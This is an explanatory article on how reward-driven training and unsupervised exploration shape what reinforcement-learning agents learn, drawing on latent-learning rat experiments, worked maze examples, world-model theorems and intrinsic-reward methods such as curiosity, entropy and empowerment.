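# Reward-Driven Training and Unsupervised Exploration: How Each Shapes What Artificial Agents Learn

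## What an artificial agent can learn, with and without reward

An artificial agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that acts on its surroundings, observes what happens and changes its later behaviour in response. It starts out knowing little or nothing about how those surroundings work, so it has to learn from experience that, for example, one corridor ends in a wall or a certain move in a game tends to come before a win. A learned link from a situation or an action to something else is called an association.

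Researchers have two main ways of getting an agent to form associations. In reward-driven training, a designer specifies an extrinsic reward, a number that scores the agent's behaviour on a task, and the agent adjusts itself to collect more of it. In unsupervised exploration, the agent has no such score. It may act at random or follow an intrinsic reward, a number it computes from its own experience, such as the size of its prediction error or the novelty of a place. The two methods can leave an agent with very different knowledge. An agent trained to fetch food from the end of one corridor may have learned nothing about the other corridors, while one that has wandered through all of them may be able to predict what it will observe throughout the building but have no rule for reaching any particular place.

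### The vocabulary, in a small maze

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choices made step by step. They are easiest to follow in an example small enough to work out entirely by hand.

An agent starts each run at a point S. The only way forward leads to a junction J, where the agent can go left into room L or right into room R. Room L contains food, which the designer represents as a reward of 1 on arrival. Arriving in R brings a reward of 0, as does the step from S to J. The run ends when the agent enters either room.

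The four places in the junction maze are its states. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Left and right are actions. A transition is a single step, consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can be fixed (at J, always go left) or partly random (at J, go left with 80% probability). Murphy (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, that real observations often reveal less than the full state. A robot that sees a door may be in any of several places with similar doors, and each place calls for a different action. The junction maze avoids this problem because the agent always sees exactly where it is.

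Since rewards can come late, an agent needs some way of counting the future. The return adds up all the rewards from now on and multiplies each by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the junction maze the discount is 0.9, so a reward one step further away counts for nine tenths as much. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours agents that reach their goals quickly. With a discount of 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. With a discount of 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

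### Four kinds of association

An agent in the junction maze could learn any of the following, and it could learn some of them without the others.

| Association | Usual notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation to response | the policy, π(a given s) | At J, go left |
| Situation to value | V(s), or Q(s, a) for an action in a state | J is a good place to be |
| State and action to next state | p(s′ given s, a) | Left from J leads to L |
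| Skill to outcome | a policy for reaching a goal g, π(a given s, g) | "Forward, then left" ends in L |

Only the link from situation to value needs a reward to be defined, because a value is an expected sum of rewards. The reward need not come from a designer. An agent that rewards itself for novelty can assign high values to unfamiliar places, but these values predict novelty and carry no information about food.

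An agent doesn't need reward to link situations to responses. Any agent with a policy has such links, even if a programmer wrote the policy or the agent settled on "left" by accident. It can also acquire them by copying what a human demonstrator did at J. Reward becomes relevant in judging whether going left is any good, and reward-driven training strengthens the responses that lead to reward.

Turning left at J has the same result whether the food is in L, in R or nowhere, and an agent can learn that result by turning left and comparing what happens with its prediction. A learned predictor of this kind is a world model. In Murphy's account of model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a transition function and a separate reward function, then computes a policy from both. The transition function alone would not determine a policy, since even a perfect map of the maze gives the agent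 no reason to prefer L to R.

A skill is a policy that an agent can run as a unit, such as a way of getting to room L, and its outcome is the state in which it tends to end. The link between a skill and its outcome can also be defined without reward, but practising the skill usually involves one. In the goal-conditioned version that Murphy describes, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal state g and 0 otherwise. This formula is the same whether g is L or R, so it doesn't rank either room above the other. A designer who wants the agent to get food still has to specify which room it should go to.

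A value also combines in one number where an action leads and how much reward the agent gets there. If someone moves the food from L to R, the agent's old values for the two turns are wrong, but everything it knew about where its actions lead is still true.

### The teaching signal and the choice of experience

The same reinforcement-learning algorithm can produce a reward-driven agent or an exploring one, so agents cannot be sorted into these two groups by algorithm. Q-learning, a standard example, estimates the return of each action in each state and then prefers the action with the highest estimate. At every transition, its learning rule takes in a state, an action, a next state and a number, and the arithmetic is the same whether the number stands for food or for novelty. One common intrinsic reward, the exploration bonus, is large when the agent has seldom tried a given action in a given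 state. Murphy describes adding this bonus to the regular reward. If the designer then removes the regular reward and keeps the bonus, the reward-driven agent becomes an exploring one with the same learning rule.

Two other questions distinguish the cases better: what supplies the teaching signal, the quantity that the agent uses to correct itself, and what determines which experiences it learns from? People often treat these as one question because they have the same answer in the most familiar kind of training, where a robot learns by trial and error from a designer's score and uses only data that its current policy has generated (on-policy data). The score determines which actions the robot reinforces, and since the robot then repeats those actions, the score also determines what it sees next.

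The signal an agent learns from can easily be separated from whatever chooses its experiences. Q-learning can use transitions produced by another policy, including a human demonstrator's. In that case the agent still learns from reward, but the demonstrator has chosen the experiences. A language model in its first phase of training learns by predicting text that people have collected, so it learns from prediction error rather than a task reward, but it doesn't explore. A curious agent, which seeks out novelty or its own prediction errors, uses a single number both to learn and to choose its experiences, but that number is an intrinsic reward rather than an external one.

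Most practical systems combine reward-driven learning with exploration. Even a purely reward-driven agent has to try actions that it does not yet rate highly. Otherwise, an agent that happened to turn right on its first run might never find the food on the left. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent still learns from reward but picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the best current estimate.

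If a rewarded agent and an exploring agent learn different things, the difference may come from their training signals or from the places they visited. A researcher who varied both at once cannot tell which.

### Rats in a maze without food

Psychologists argued about learning without reward long before anyone could test it in a program. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), a history of the dispute, describes the two camps. Edward Thorndike, Clark Hull and others held that animals learn links from situation to response, and Thorndike and Hull thought these links depended on reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) gives a popular analogy of the period, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats also learn what leads to what.

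Letting rats run a maze with no food in it can help decide between the two explanations. If food forms the learned links, a rat that has run the maze without food should have learned almost nothing, and once food appears it should improve about as slowly as a rat new to the maze.

Hugh Blodgett tested whether rats learn a maze without a food reward in *The effect of the introduction of reward upon the maze performance of rats* (1929). He ran three groups through a six-unit maze once a day. The control group found food at the end from the first day. A second group ate only later, in the home cage, for the first six days and first found food in the maze on day seven. A third group first found it there on day three. While the maze held no food, the second and third groups' errors fell only a little. Their errors dropped steeply right after the first run that ended in food. Blodgett concluded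 that the rats had been learning more than they showed. He called this latent learning, meaning learning that is not useful for the present task and shows only when a later task requires it.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (1930), with a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group of hungry rats always found food in the goal box, one never did, and one found it from day 11 onwards. Because a rat reached the food only at the end of its run, day 12 was the first day the food could affect the switched group's performance. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, that group performed as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day, and continued to do so. The group that never found food shows what more practice without food would have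 done.

Tolman thought the rats had already learned which state follows from each state and action, and that a single meal supplied the missing value. Edwin Guthrie, by contrast, explained learning as the conditioning of responses. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), Tolman objected that in latent learning, the animal learns before the correct responses become at all prominent in its behavior. It is hard to see how a rat could be strengthening a response that it does not yet reliably make.

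The behaviourists replied, reasonably, that a rat can be rewarded without food. When an unfed rat reached the end of the maze, the experimenter lifted it out and returned it to its home cage. Release from the maze may well be a small reward for a rat, and it always came at the same spot. The unfed rats could therefore have been forming weak but ordinary rewarded habits all along, with little incentive to display them until there was something to eat. Some of the data fit this explanation. In both Blodgett's results and Tolman and Honzik's, the unfed rats made gradually fewer errors before any food arrived. B. Reynolds, who repeated Blodgett's experiment in 1945, found clear improvement during the unfed period and no sudden drop in errors afterwards, and Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale reported the same.

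In 1949, John Seward designed an experiment to avoid this objection. He let rats explore a T-maze with one white arm and one black for half an hour, without food and without removing them when they reached the end of an arm. Then he put food in one of the arms. These rats learned to go there much faster than rats that had never seen the maze. Removal cannot have favoured either arm, although some of the advantage may have come from familiarity with the apparatus. A defender of reinforcement could still answer that looking around is itself rewarding to a rat. That answer saves the theory by counting as reward what designers of artificial agents class as intrinsic reward, and the disagreement is then largely about what to call reward.

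In later work, the effect looks less uniform than in the two famous graphs. *Human latent inhibition*, which reviews this history, notes that unrewarded exposure to a maze sometimes sped up later learning and sometimes slowed it down. One explanation was that habits picked up in the empty maze helped when they suited the new task and hindered learning when they conflicted with it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) discusses an experiment with five groups of rats, in which the form of the unrewarded exposure had a significant effect on how the rats learned once there was a reward. Some rats merely got used to confinement, while others explored the maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later be.

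Textbooks have tended to overstate what the latent learning experiments show. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and identified as persistent errors the claims that the experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and that behavioural theories could not explain them. The safer conclusion is that rats that have explored a maze without food can need much less rewarded practice than rats new to it. Latent learning also does not establish Tolman's later, bolder claim that rats carry a map of their surroundings. He tested that claim in a different experiment, in which rats had to find a new shortcut after he blocked the familiar path. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that this experiment replicates poorly.

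The behaviourists' objection is easier to meet with a program. A designer can set the reward in the junction maze to 0 on every transition, including the last, and read the code to confirm that the learning rule uses no other score. If the agent then correctly predicts that left leads to L, it has learned this without reward in the strictest sense, which nobody could establish for a rat.

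## How an external reward shapes what is learned

When the designer puts the food back in room L, the agent has a score to learn from again. Under most rules for learning from such a score, the agent changes an estimate when the reward differs from what it expected. This limits which associations it forms, because a cue or place that adds nothing to the prediction of reward leaves no error to learn from.

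### Blocking

The simplest version comes from research on animals. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for how strongly an animal comes to associate a cue, such as a tone or a light, with food or a shock. For a cue B, the change in one trial is

ΔV_B = α(λ − V_total)

Here V_B is the strength of the association between B and the outcome, λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and V_total adds up the strengths of all the cues present on that trial. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the animal corrects at once. (The original equation has separate rates for the cue and the outcome, but one number is enough here.)

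The error depends on the summed strength of all the cues present. Suppose a tone A comes before food on ten trials, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The strength of A rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and reaches 0.999 on the tenth trial. The experimenter then adds a light B, so that both cues come before the food. The error is only 0.001, and B gains half of that, 0.0005. A gains the same amount, the total reaches 1, and learning stops. If tone and light had appeared together from the start, each would have gained 0.5 on the first trial. Food follows the light every time in both cases, and the only difference is what the animal could already predict from the tone.

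Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats a few years before the equation appeared. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise showed little fear of a light that he later added to the noise, while rats without the earlier training did fear the light. The equation also predicts that blocking should fail if the experimenter doubles the reward on the trial when the light first appears, because the error is then about 1 and the light gains about 0.5.

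A light blocked by a tone is still a good sign of food, and it would be useful to an animal that could no longer hear the tone. But the animal can make little use of the light, because it stored almost no link between light and food. Blocking results from error correction, so it would also occur in a learner that predicted something other than reward. But a learner that predicts its next observation also has to predict the light, and can learn that the light comes with the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't learn this, because it has no term for a link between two cues.

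### Values in the junction maze

The Rescorla-Wagner rule compares a prediction with an outcome at the end of a trial. In the junction maze, the step from S to J brings no reward, so the agent needs another way to learn that this step is worth taking. Temporal-difference learning counts the value of the next state as part of the outcome. After each step, the agent computes the temporal-difference error

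δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received, V(s) is the value it had given to the state it left and V(s′) is the value of the state it reached. It then multiplies δ by the learning rate and adds the result to V(s). The same calculation works for the value of an action in a state.

Suppose the agent always goes left at J. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount is 0.9 as before. The agent updates each value right after taking the step, so it updates S before J. On the first run, the step from S leads to J, which still has a value of 0, so the value of leaving S stays at 0. The left turn then brings a reward of 1, and its value rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second run, J's value of 0.5 is discounted to 0.45, and the value of leaving S rises halfway to 0.45, reaching 0.225.

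| Run | Value of leaving S | Value of going left at J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more runs the two values approach 0.9 and 1, which are the true returns.

Now the designer moves the food to room R. On the next run, the agent steps from S to J. The value of J is still 0.875, so the value of leaving S rises from 0.45 to 0.62, even though the food is no longer on the left. The agent then turns left, finds nothing and halves the value of the left turn to 0.44. Each further run halves that value again, but it stays above 0, the value of the right turn, which the agent has never tried. Only a random action can now lead the agent to the food. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.2, the agent turns right on one run in ten, so it needs ten runs on average to find the food.

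Telling the agent where the food is would not help, because it has no separate record of the food's location to correct. A model-based agent stores that location in its reward function, so after a single correction it can work out the new route before taking a step.

This learner would also behave differently from Tolman and Honzik's rats, whose maze had fourteen units in a row. With one-step updates in this order, the first run that ends in food changes only the value of the last choice. The second run changes the value of the choice before it, and the first choice doesn't get a value above 0 until the fourteenth run. The rats, however, caught up with the regularly fed group after a single meal. A designer can close much of this gap by having the agent store each run and update the values backwards from the end, but the agent then stores the order of its steps as well as a list of values.

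### Changing the policy directly

An agent can also learn from reward without storing values for its actions. In a policy gradient method, it adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, so that actions become more likely if they did better than expected. Ronald Williams published a standard version, REINFORCE, in 1992. Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex*, use it in this form for a unit that either fires or stays silent:

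Δw = α(r − r̄)(y − p)x

The weight w belongs to a connection that carries the input x. The unit fires with probability p, and y is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. The reward is r, and r̄ is the reward the agent expected.

In the junction maze, suppose the unit fires when the agent goes left, and x is always 1. The food is in L again, the probability of going left is p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. If the agent goes left, both brackets equal 0.5 and the weight rises by 0.25. If it goes right and finds nothing, both brackets equal −0.5 and the weight again rises by 0.25. Either way, the probability of going left on the next run rises to about 0.56.

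For longer tasks, the return G takes the place of the single reward, and the average update has the direction

E[(G − b) ∇ log π(a given s)]

The second factor is the direction of weight change that most quickly makes the chosen action more likely. The first factor determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline b, which has the same role as r̄, makes individual updates less erratic without changing their average. On average, the updates follow the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which it increases fastest.

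### The two channels

Reward weights the agent's learning updates. It also changes the agent's policy, which affects the states the agent visits.

The effect of the second channel is easy to calculate in the junction maze. Averaged over both turns, the update has a size of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent is equally likely to turn either way and 0.0099 once it goes left 99% of the time. If the food then moves to R, the average update towards the right is about 25 times smaller than it would have been at the start, because the agent rarely goes right. The same lack of data limits anything else the agent learns from these runs. A world model trained alongside the policy would get, on average, one observation of room R in every hundred runs, even though its learning rule does not use reward. Experiments that keep the learner the same and vary only its experience can separate the two channels.

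The first channel can lead to omissions even in places the agent visits all the time. Suppose a lamp at J is randomly blue or red, and its colour is unrelated to where the food is. Let the agent estimate the value of J as w₀ + w₁c, where c is 1 for blue and −1 for red. The return is the same for both colours, so the errors on blue runs and red runs push w₁ in opposite directions and balance only when w₁ is 0. Training therefore brings w₁ to 0 even if it started elsewhere, and the agent's estimate of value does not depend on the colour, although the agent has seen the lamp on every run.

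In a larger network, the colour may remain encoded in a hidden unit that does not affect the output, so irrelevant features do not necessarily disappear. The outcome depends partly on the network's capacity and on what else it has to learn. Granato and colleagues varied both in their model of the visual cortex, which had to sort 64 simple images by colour, shape or size, with the other two properties irrelevant in each task. One layer of the network, with either 10 or 50 units, learned from a mixture of REINFORCE and an unsupervised rule that favours accurate reconstruction of the image. A balanced mixture worked best. With too much unsupervised learning, the layer under-represented the features that the task required. With too much reward-driven learning, the network started slowly and then got stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change could improve.

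### Objects that an agent passes but never has to find

The lamp could never have been useful, but what the rats encountered in the empty maze in the latent learning experiments became useful later. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for simulated agents. The mazes consist of small square rooms connected by doors, and each contains 20 objects. The agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it. It receives a cue for one of the objects and has to go there. In every maze, 15 of the objects serve as goals during training. The other 5 never do, but the agent passes them many times on its way to something else.

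The reward-driven agents trained on 3,072 fixed mazes, some of which came up far more often than others, and had to reach five goals in a row in each episode. They were also trained with a second loss for reconstructing their visual and text inputs, so the network had to encode the five unused objects at least while they were in view. Without that loss, it might never have encoded them, much as the agent in the junction maze can ignore the lamp.

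The agents navigated well to the 15 familiar goals, even from starting points they had not trained on. They performed much worse on the 5 other objects, and some of their success there could have come from searching the maze until the object appeared. Reconstructing an object when it is in view evidently does not teach an agent how to reach it from elsewhere.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agent access to its stored memories of past episodes. For each task, they chose at least one episode that contained relevant information and mixed it with irrelevant ones. Navigation to the 5 objects improved significantly but stayed far below the level for familiar goals. One possible reason is that the agent stored the memories when it first experienced the episodes, and its network had changed since. The agent also needed practice in using such memories. When the researchers trained it on episodes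 with a single goal, or on only 100 mazes, supplying past episodes no longer led to strong performance on the unused objects. The researchers also did the hardest part themselves by choosing the relevant episodes, which an independent agent would have to find among all its past experience.

The reward does not seem to explain the weak results on the 5 objects. In a second version of the maze test, the agent learned by imitating optimal routes, with no reward, and again did poorly on objects that had never been goals. Lampinen and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences based on 4,096 codebooks. Each codebook lists a substitute for each of 40 symbols. Some of these pairs appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a message written with it. The trained network could reproduce the whole definition, but its success at encoding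 messages with the unused pairs was close to zero. Supplying the definition fixed this almost completely, but only if the training data also contained examples that combined a definition with a message. Without such examples, the network got only about 6% right even when given the definition.

Like the rewarded agent, the imitating agent and the codebook network were trained on examples that demonstrated some uses of the information and omitted others. What each network stored in its weights served the uses it was trained on. The weak navigation to unused objects is therefore evidence about task-driven training in general, of which reward-driven training is one kind.

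Lampinen and colleagues present the result as a gap between artificial and natural intelligence, but the size of the gap is unknown because nobody has run the rats and the agents through comparable tests. Blodgett's rats improved after they had found food in the maze at least once, whereas the agents had to reach an unused object without ever having been rewarded for visiting it. A closer parallel is Tolman's description of rats that ignored food and water when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and later ran straight to the right place.

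### Maps that emerge from reward

If an agent needs to know the layout of a place to do its task, reward can be enough to make it learn that layout. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, in virtual copies of real houses. The blind agents could sense only their own movement and had to infer collisions from it. The network was general-purpose, with a memory but no component for maps, and the only training signal was a reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

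The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses they had never been in. Their routes were moderately efficient, scoring 62.9% on a measure that gives 100% for always succeeding by the shortest path. A hand-written strategy that walks towards the goal, follows any wall it hits and is always told whether to follow it left or right scored 46%. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving with longer memory until it covered about a thousand steps.

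To find out what was in that memory, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent complete a route and then copied its final memory into a second blind agent at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0%. Second agents with an empty memory also scored above 62.9%, so part of this gain did not come from the first agent's knowledge. The copied memory's advantage over an empty one, which is the fairer comparison, was 13 points. A memory from an untrained network that had been led along the same route was no better than an empty one. The copied memory was equally useful for the way back, which suggests that it held more than a list of turns.

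The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the real plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained network. Some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about how houses usually look, but the lower overlap in the untrained control shows that this was not the whole explanation.

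These maps had gaps, which is consistent with the rest of the evidence. When an agent took a detour that looped back on itself, its memory contained much less about the detour than about the rest of the route. An agent trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths there and failed every time in a new house. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test with agents that had a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suspect that sighted agents can navigate using simpler methods, and that reward produces a map only when there is no easier way to do the task.

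### Proofs that capable agents must encode a world model

The blind agents are a single case, and another design might have solved the same task differently. Some researchers have recently tried to rule out that possibility mathematically. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, anyone who can observe its choices can use them to work out how its environment behaves.

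The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the rooms in the junction maze lead back to S, and the door to L sticks, so that a left turn gets the agent into L only 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to try the left turn ten times and get through the door either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. For k = 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of 0.65. For k = 7, "more than 7" has a probability of only 0.38, so a competent agent switches to "at most 7". An observer who sees the agent switch between k = 6 and k = 7 can conclude, without trying the door, that it opens about 70% of the time.

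Richens and colleagues call the number of subgoals that an agent has to complete in order the depth n of the goal. They assume that for every goal up to this depth, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer's estimate P̂ of any transition probability P then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability is 0.7 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. An agent that fails more often can encode an equally accurate model if it maintains its performance at greater depth. The model may still lack very rare transitions, because the error can be large relative to a small probability. Richens and colleagues prove that if the agent is only good at goals that concern the next step, its choices do not narrow down the transition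 probabilities at all.

These are strong assumptions about performance. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent always sees the full state and never acts at random. Two later papers relax some of these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes notes that in a partially observed environment, an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing its first action well and then moving at random, since nothing penalises it for taking a long time. The first action still depends on the transition probability, but the rest of its behaviour involves no navigational skill. He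 adds that the result might fail if speed mattered. The result also depends on goals that refer to the true state of the environment. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to perform well on average rather than on every goal. The agent again places bets, and the proof depends on how much wrong bets lower its success rate. If an outcome has a probability of 70% and the agent bets against it one time in ten, its success rate is 5.7% below the best possible. An agent with a small average shortfall therefore cannot often bet the wrong way on outcomes whose probabilities are far from 50%. When the agent sees only part of the state, two places may look the same but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory does not distinguish between them must fall short of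 the best possible success rate in at least one.

| Result | Agent | What the agent sees | Performance required | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Never acts at random | The full state | Near the best possible on every goal up to depth n | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | May act at random | All or part of the state | More than half the best possible on every goal up to a given depth | Transition probabilities |
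| Nayebi | May act at random | All or part of the state | Good on average over a chosen set of bets | Transition probabilities if it sees the full state, otherwise predictions of the observations it bets on |

All of these theorems assume an agent that already performs well. They do not show that training, with reward or otherwise, will produce one. Richens and colleagues also ran a small experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the transition probabilities recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is evidence that the recovery method tolerates imperfect agents. Because the agents learned from data collected by a random policy, the experiment provides no evidence about what they would have learned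 from reward-driven data collection.

### Whether the findings conflict

Richens and colleagues proved that agents that do well on the whole range of goals contain a model of their world. The agents in the maze test that fail to learn where 5 objects are do not contradict this proof, because they are poor at reaching those objects and so do not meet its condition. More generally, Nayebi states that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. An agent that can reach 15 objects from anywhere in a maze may well have learned where most of the doors lead, but it can reach those 15 without having linked the red sphere, say, to its room.

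The results from the blind agents are also compatible with the maze results, because the blind agents held their maps in working memory. Each house was new to them, so their weights could not contain its floor plan. They had learned from reward how to build a map during an episode, and they needed this map to reach their current goal. The agents in the maze test returned to the same mazes repeatedly and had to use knowledge from earlier episodes. When Lampinen and colleagues made an earlier episode available to working memory again, part of the missing ability appeared.

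Some of the apparent disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model. In the theorems, an agent has a world model if an outsider can calculate the transition probabilities from its choices. This is a weaker condition than having a predictor that the agent can consult when it gets a new goal. Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. They also note that an agent may know how its environment works but plan too badly for the method to detect that knowledge. Poor navigation to the 5 objects therefore does not prove that the network contains no information about where they are.

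It is still unclear how many goals an agent must train on to be able to handle others. Richens and colleagues suggest that some sets of simple tasks would teach an agent enough about its world to handle, in principle, any other task there. But in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, training on 15 goals in each maze did not have that effect, even with thousands of mazes and an added incentive to encode everything in view. They kept the number of goal objects fixed at 15, so their results cannot show whether training on 19 of the objects would have helped the agent find the twentieth.

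## How exploration without external reward shapes what is learned

For an agent without a task, the 15 goal objects in the maze test matter no more than the 5 that never served as goals. If it learns by predicting what comes next, it can check its prediction at every step, wherever it goes.

### Learning from every transition

Suppose the food in the junction maze is in L and a new agent turns right on its first run. It expected no reward and found none, so the temporal-difference error is 0 and its values stay as they were. A world model does learn from this run. At first it gives each room a probability of 0.5 after a right turn. Let its loss for a transition be

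loss = −log p(s′ given s, a)

which is 0 when the model was certain of what happened and grows as the probability it had given to that outcome shrinks. The first arrival in R costs 0.69. If the agent then moves the probability halfway to 1 after each visit, the loss is 0.29 on the second right turn and 0.13 on the third. For positions or images, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation.

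Neither loss measures what is useful. Reward-driven training taught the agent to ignore the colour of the lamp at J when estimating value. An agent that predicts everything it will observe at J must guess the colour on every run and is wrong half the time. Camera images contain far more detail of this kind. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found that curious agents did badly in every environment when they had to predict raw pixels, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error.

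A world model also depends on where the agent has been. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call exploration blind when the agent picks actions without using any information. Blind exploration can be enough when there are few states, but it reaches distant states slowly. In open space, a random walker's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so getting twice as far takes four times as many steps. Intrinsic rewards are meant to speed this up, and the main ones fall into three families.

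### Curiosity

The simplest reward for curiosity is the error of the agent's own world model:

r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and f predicts the features of the next observation. The model learns to reduce the prediction error, while the policy learns to find transitions where that error is large. In the junction maze, the agent tries both turns until it can predict the result of each, after which nothing there attracts it. By then it has learned which state follows a given state and action, and its values for places that were once unfamiliar have fallen.

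The features determine which surprises the agent is rewarded for. One way to learn them is to train a network to predict, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. These inverse-dynamics features tend to keep whatever the agent can affect immediately. Burda and colleagues point out that they may leave out important things the agent cannot affect.

Random network distillation, a method from 2018, avoids predicting the consequences of actions at all:

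r = ‖g(s′) − h(s′)‖²

The network h has fixed random weights. The agent trains a second network, g, to reproduce h's output on the states it visits. Its reward is g's error, which is small in familiar states and large in states unlike any it has seen. The agent learns to recognise familiar states and how to get away from them. The reward formula does not include the action, so this reward alone gives the agent no model of where its actions lead.

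With ensemble disagreement, the agent trains K world models on the same experience, each from different starting weights, and rewards itself for the spread of their predictions around the average prediction f̄:

r = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

The sticky door, which opens on 70% of attempts, shows how rewarding disagreement between models differs from rewarding prediction error. If an opening counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that has learned the right probability still has an average squared error of 0.21, so an agent that seeks prediction error can remain drawn to the door. Once all the models have learned the 70% probability, they agree with one another, and the disagreement reward falls to 0.

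### Entropy

Another family of rewards pays the agent for spreading its visits evenly. The measure of evenness is the entropy

H = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of visits that go to state s. An agent that ends nine runs in ten in L has an entropy of 0.33 over the two rooms. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum.

Counting visits works in a maze with four states but fails with camera images, since hardly any two are identical. Active pre-training, which Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, uses distance instead. The agent looks up the k visited states whose features are closest to those of the current state and computes

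r = log(1 + (1/k) Σ ‖φ(s) − φ(sᵢ)‖)

The reward is 2.3 when the nearest visited states are at an average distance of 9, and 0.69 when that average is 1. The agent therefore moves towards regions it has rarely visited. It learns a policy that reaches a wide range of states and value estimates that indicate where visits are sparse. It also collects varied experience that could be used to train a world model, although computing the reward requires no prediction.

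This kind of exploration depends on which observations count as near each other. Active pre-training trains the features of an observation to match those of a slightly distorted copy. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* that features learned this way do not predict the future. Two places that look alike can therefore count as neighbours even when it takes many steps to get from one to the other.

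### Competence

An agent can pass through every room without being able to return to any of them on purpose. Competence rewards pay for control. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much the agent's choice of action determines where it ends up:

E(s) = max [H(S′ given s) − H(S′ given s, A)]

The first entropy measures how varied the next states are, and the second measures how uncertain the next state remains once the action A is known. The maximum is over ways of choosing actions. At S the agent has one action with one result, so its empowerment is 0. At J it has two turns with different results, so its empowerment is 0.69. If the floor at J is so slippery that the agent slides into a random room whichever way it turns, the results are as varied as before, but the second entropy is also 0.69, so empowerment is 0. An agent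 that maximised the entropy of its visits would treat the two floors the same.

To estimate empowerment, the agent has to learn which outcomes its actions control, and it comes to assign high value to states that offer many options. The calculation becomes very hard for long sequences of actions, and Mohamed and colleagues call the full objective intractable.

A related method learns a set of skills that an observer could tell apart by their outcomes. Before each run, the agent picks a skill z at random and follows the policy for that skill. A second network, the discriminator q, looks at the states the agent reaches and guesses which skill it was using. The reward is

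r = log q(z given s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking z in the first place. With two skills that both turn at random, the discriminator can only guess, and the reward averages 0. If one skill happens to go left slightly more often, the discriminator picks up the difference and the reward reinforces it. Once one skill always ends in L and the other in R, each earns 0.69.

This reward directly trains the agent to link skills to outcomes. Which skill leads to which room is arbitrary, and the agent gains nothing by making the outcomes more different than the discriminator needs to tell them apart. Two skills that stop in opposite corners of L also earn the full reward, even though neither leads to R.

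### The successor representation

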